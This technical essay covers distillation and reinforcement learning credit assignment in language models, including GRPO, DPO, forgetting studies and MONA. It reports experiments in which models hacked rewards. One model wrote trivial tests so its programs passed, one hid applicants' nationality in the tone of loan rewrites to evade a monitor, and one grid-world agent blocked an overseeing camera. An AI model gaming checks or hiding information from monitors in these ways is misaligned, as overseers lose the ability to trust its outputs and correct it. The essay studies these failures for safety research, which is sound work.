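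In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) train the student on the teacher's texts, without sampling from the student during training. The training target mixes the token the teacher chose with the teacher's full list of probabilities for that position. This mixture beat the full list alone, which is surprising because the list contains more information. The student trained on the mixture matched the teacher less closely on prefixes written by the teacher but more closely on prefixes the student wrote itself.

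They explain this by dividing text into "bridges", where the next token must be exactly right, and "gardens", where many tokens will do. In a calculation, changing a plus sign to a minus ruins what follows, but replacing "excellent" with "great" in a conversation usually does no harm. Training on single chosen tokens concentrates the student's probability, which makes it safer on bridges, while training on the full list preserves variety in gardens. Across seven pairs of models, versions that adjust the mixture to the context did better than the on-policy methods compared and used 9.7 times fewer training resources.

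With unlimited data and a student that could represent the teacher exactly, the two targets would give the same result, so the benefit must arise because the data or the student's capacity is limited. The paper measures exposure bias as the student's extra divergence from the teacher on the student's own prefixes, which assumes that the teacher's predictions are reliable on those prefixes. The work on reversed exposure bias casts doubt on that assumption, so the scores on reasoning and programming tests are better evidence for the method than the measured fall in exposure bias.

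## Reinforcement learning in today's language models and what it does to myopia

Pretraining gives a token no credit for what follows it, and neither does on-policy distillation as developers usually run it. After pretraining, developers now train most large language models with reinforcement learning, which gives every token credit for how the whole response turns out.

Before that stage, developers usually fine-tune the model on example responses, which is teacher forcing again. Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

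1. The model writes several complete responses to each prompt. If it is an agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a web browser, it works through the whole task several times. Each attempt is an episode.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each episode.
3. The software compares each score with the others.
4. Training raises the probability of every token that the model chose in the better episodes and lowers it in the worse ones.

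The update is essentially the REINFORCE update that MIXER applied to translation in 2015. The main change is in where the reward comes from.

### Rewards from people and from programs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, $r$. The standard assumption is that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

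$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

so a lead of two points means that 88% of people would choose $y_1$.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution. The reward is typically 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) noted that the most capable models were almost always trained with a learned reward model, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned from their own samples by reinforcement learning.

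Both kinds of training commonly use the objective

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,KL\big[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $p_0$ is the model before this stage. The KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, discourages the model from moving far from $p_0$.

A common algorithm for verifiable rewards is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

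$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group's average score is the baseline. If one of four responses is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three each get −0.58. As with REINFORCE, all the tokens in a response share its advantage. If all four responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

### From 0.5 to 0.73

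Suppose that a model has learned the two-token language perfectly, so it starts with *a* half of the time. Training now gives a reward of 1 to every text that ends in *c* and 0 to the rest, with $\beta=1$. If $p$ is the new probability of *a*, the objective (with natural logarithms in the penalty) is

$$p-p\ln 2p-(1-p)\ln 2(1-p)$$

Its slope is $1-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at $p=e/(1+e)$, or about 0.73.

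The reward depends only on the second token, but training can usefully change only the first. The model already writes *c* after every *a*. It never writes *c* after *b*, so training never reinforces *bc*, which would also earn the reward. Training raises the probability of *a* only because of the token that follows it. If each token got credit only for a reward at its own position, as in distillation with zero discount, the probability of *a* would stay at 0.5.

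The earlier drift to 0.66 favored *a* because texts that start with *a* are easier to predict. Here the reward determines which opening the training favors. If texts ending in *d* or *e* earned the reward instead, the same training would favor *b*, even though texts that start with *b* are harder to predict.

### Credit ends with the episode

Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for an episode with total reward $R$ and baseline $b$ is

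$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t\in M}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $M$ is the set of positions that the model wrote. Search results, error messages and users' replies also enter the prefix, but the sum leaves them out because the model didn't choose them. They can still affect $R$. A token therefore gets credit for what it causes a tool, a website or a person to do, as long as the effect reaches the reward.

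If the episode is a single reply, the model gets no credit if the user comes back the next day. If the episode is a whole conversation, a question in the model's first reply can get credit for information the user gives in their fifth message. An agent trained on tasks that last several hours can get credit at the end for its first command.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) stated this limit formally in *MONA*. In their terms, an agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could get more reward by controlling that quantity directly. At step $i$ of an episode with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning creates such incentives for every state and reward from $i$ to $T$. A reward can still reflect predictions about later events, as when a person prefers advice that seems likely to work next month. But then the model learns to give advice that the person expects to work, whether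 or not it does.

### Credit without the model's own text

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can give credit for consequences without sampling from the model. It trains on recorded pairs of responses and makes the whole preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose that people prefer texts ending in *c* to other texts 73% of the time. That corresponds to a reward one point higher for texts ending in *c*, so DPO with a penalty weight of 1 also moves *a* to 0.73, even though the model generates no text during training.

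Swamy and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards, and the optimizer finds the exact solution, both methods produce the same model. Sampling adds no information about what people want, because the reward model was trained on the same recorded comparisons.

In practice, sampling did help. Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family to write summaries, using DPO with the same settings for an offline and an online version. The offline version used the recorded comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher.

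More samples alone did not explain the gap, because nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved the result. Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn the simpler task from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among models that do well by a simple standard. They tested this in two settings where judging should be about as hard as writing:

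- For two-word summaries, the gap shrank to about one point.
- When the score was ROUGE-L, which counts words that match a reference summary in order, the gap disappeared. A judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could simply write it down.

The two-word test is weaker evidence, because such short texts also leave almost no room for a model's mistakes to build up. The ROUGE-L test doesn't have that problem, and together with the equivalence proof it suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a good judge.

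### Why on-policy training forgets less

Training on the model's own samples also keeps it close to what it already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Fine-tuning on example answers improved the new skill but damaged older ones. Reinforcement learning reached similar scores on the new task with little damage, even without a KL penalty.

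For example, suppose that texts ending in *c* or *d* count as correct. Keeping only the model's correct samples gives *ac* two thirds of the time and *bd* one third. This is the closest fully correct distribution to the original, with a divergence of 0.42 bits. If the example answers all happen to be *bd*, fine-tuning on them makes the model produce *bd* every time. That model is also always correct, but its divergence is 2 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the closest correct solution that the model can represent.

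They also tested which part of reinforcement learning mattered. A version that trained only on the model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. Divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on a toy image task and 71% in the language-model experiments.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage in models with up to 8 billion parameters. These are their results for training on Countdown, an arithmetic task. A negative loss means that the other abilities improved slightly.

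| Percentage points | Gain on Countdown | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, example answers | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, example answers | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The contrast was smaller for instruction following. Llama lost 7.7 points on other tasks when trained with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, compared with 27.8 when trained on example answers.

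These results go against the common expectation that reinforcement learning is more likely than ordinary fine-tuning to erase old abilities. The expectation arises because reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, minimizes the reverse KL divergence (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), which tends to concentrate on one kind of output. Chen and colleagues showed in a simulation that old abilities are erased this way when the model is a single bell curve. But a model made of two curves can move one to the new task and leave the other in place.

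The two groups disagree about the role of divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. But Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when they fine-tuned on the original model's own correct answers, which should be safe by the same reasoning because they come from the correct distribution closest to that model. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a small fixed sample pulls the model toward those particular answers. Chen and colleagues also report that divergence didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments.

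### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Researchers have also tried using reinforcement learning in pretraining. In one design, the model reads the beginning of an ordinary text, writes reasoning and then predicts the next token of the text. A good prediction earns a reward, so the reasoning tokens get credit for the prediction that follows them.

This credit does not necessarily extend to the text itself. If the next prefix again comes from the recorded text, each episode ends after one prediction, so the model gets no reward for making the rest of the document easier to predict.

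The choice of reward affects the probabilities that the model learns. Suppose that *d* followed *b* 60% of the time instead of half. A model that earns a point for each correct guess does best by always guessing *d*, which is right 60% of the time. If it guessed *d* only 60% of the time, it would be right 52% of the time. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true token, as the usual loss does, can avoid this distortion.

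### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method that still trains a model on its own actions but limits credit to a single step, such as one reply or one command. They call it MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA maximize

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j>i}r_j\Big]\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_i+r^A_i$$

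Ordinary reinforcement learning may discount later rewards. The approval $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing the action's consequences. Tokens within a step still share credit, so MONA is less restrictive than distillation with zero discount.

Suppose each token in the two-token language is a step and the KL penalty still applies. An overseer who sees no difference between *a* and *b* leaves the probability of *a* at 0.5. An overseer who knows that *c* follows *a* and gives *a* an approval of 1 raises it to 0.73. The model can still prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

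The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model combines several actions to get a high score in a way its developers don't want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was scored on those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and programs that passed them but did badly on independent tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the independent tests.

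**Loan applications.** The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. In the invented data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The ordinary version scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model had hidden it in the tone of the rewrites. For the same income and expenses, it described a teacher's finances more negatively if she was English than if she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary version's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed. MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

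In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid it, so the monitor didn't cause the hiding. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. An agent with a one-step horizon and good approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was very noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all.

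The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried having a frozen model complete the episode and using the result as the approval. The model being trained quickly learned to hide nationality in a tone that also influenced the frozen model.

MONA's main drawback is that a model won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until the game was over. They proved that MONA does at least as well as imitating an expert if the approval equals the reward the expert would go on to earn, but ordinary reinforcement learning can often do better. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems,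 whose failures they consider detectable and limited in harm.

### How strong the incentive to steer is

The loan experiment is direct evidence that credit for later steps can teach a model to steer them, because the two versions got the same rewards and differed only in how far the credit reached. A further test replaced the model's second step with a frozen one. Early in training, the model's trick barely required the second step to adapt. Later the model found a better trick that did require this, so its two steps had learned to work together.

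The same model took every step in this experiment, and no person took part. If a person's replies affect the reward, the model gets the same kind of credit for influencing that person, but these experiments don't measure how readily a model learns to do so.

An incentive also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the strategy it rewards. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, where both could have gained by taking turns winning at a very low price. The agents tried this, and some used their opening bids to signal how much they could pay. Their rewards rose when they cooperated, yet they always returned to ordinary bidding. The researchers think the training setup probably caused this.

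The studies of forgetting offer broader evidence that reinforcement learning changes models little, because it mostly makes existing behavior more or less frequent. But these studies measured whether models lost old abilities. A model could keep its old abilities and still learn to flatter its users more often, if it already did so occasionally and the reward favored it.

The KL penalty gives weaker protection than it appears to. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$, and removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their tests. At that setting, the optimal model multiplies the original model's odds of producing a text with reward 1 rather than one with reward 0 by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If one in a million of the original model's responses to a prompt earned the reward, more than 99% of the optimal model's responses would. In practice, training may stop long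 before it reaches the optimum, or the model may never sample the rare response.

The penalty also doesn't depend on what the change means. Raising one option's probability from 50% to 100% adds one bit of divergence, whether the options are two greetings or an honest answer and a flattering one. Farquhar and colleagues likewise object that the divergence isn't tied to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

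Short episodes give firmer protection, because a plan gets no credit for benefits that come after the episode ends. In the grid world, blocking the camera increases the reward only if the horizon is long enough to include the second box. Developers give up some of this protection when they train agents on longer tasks.
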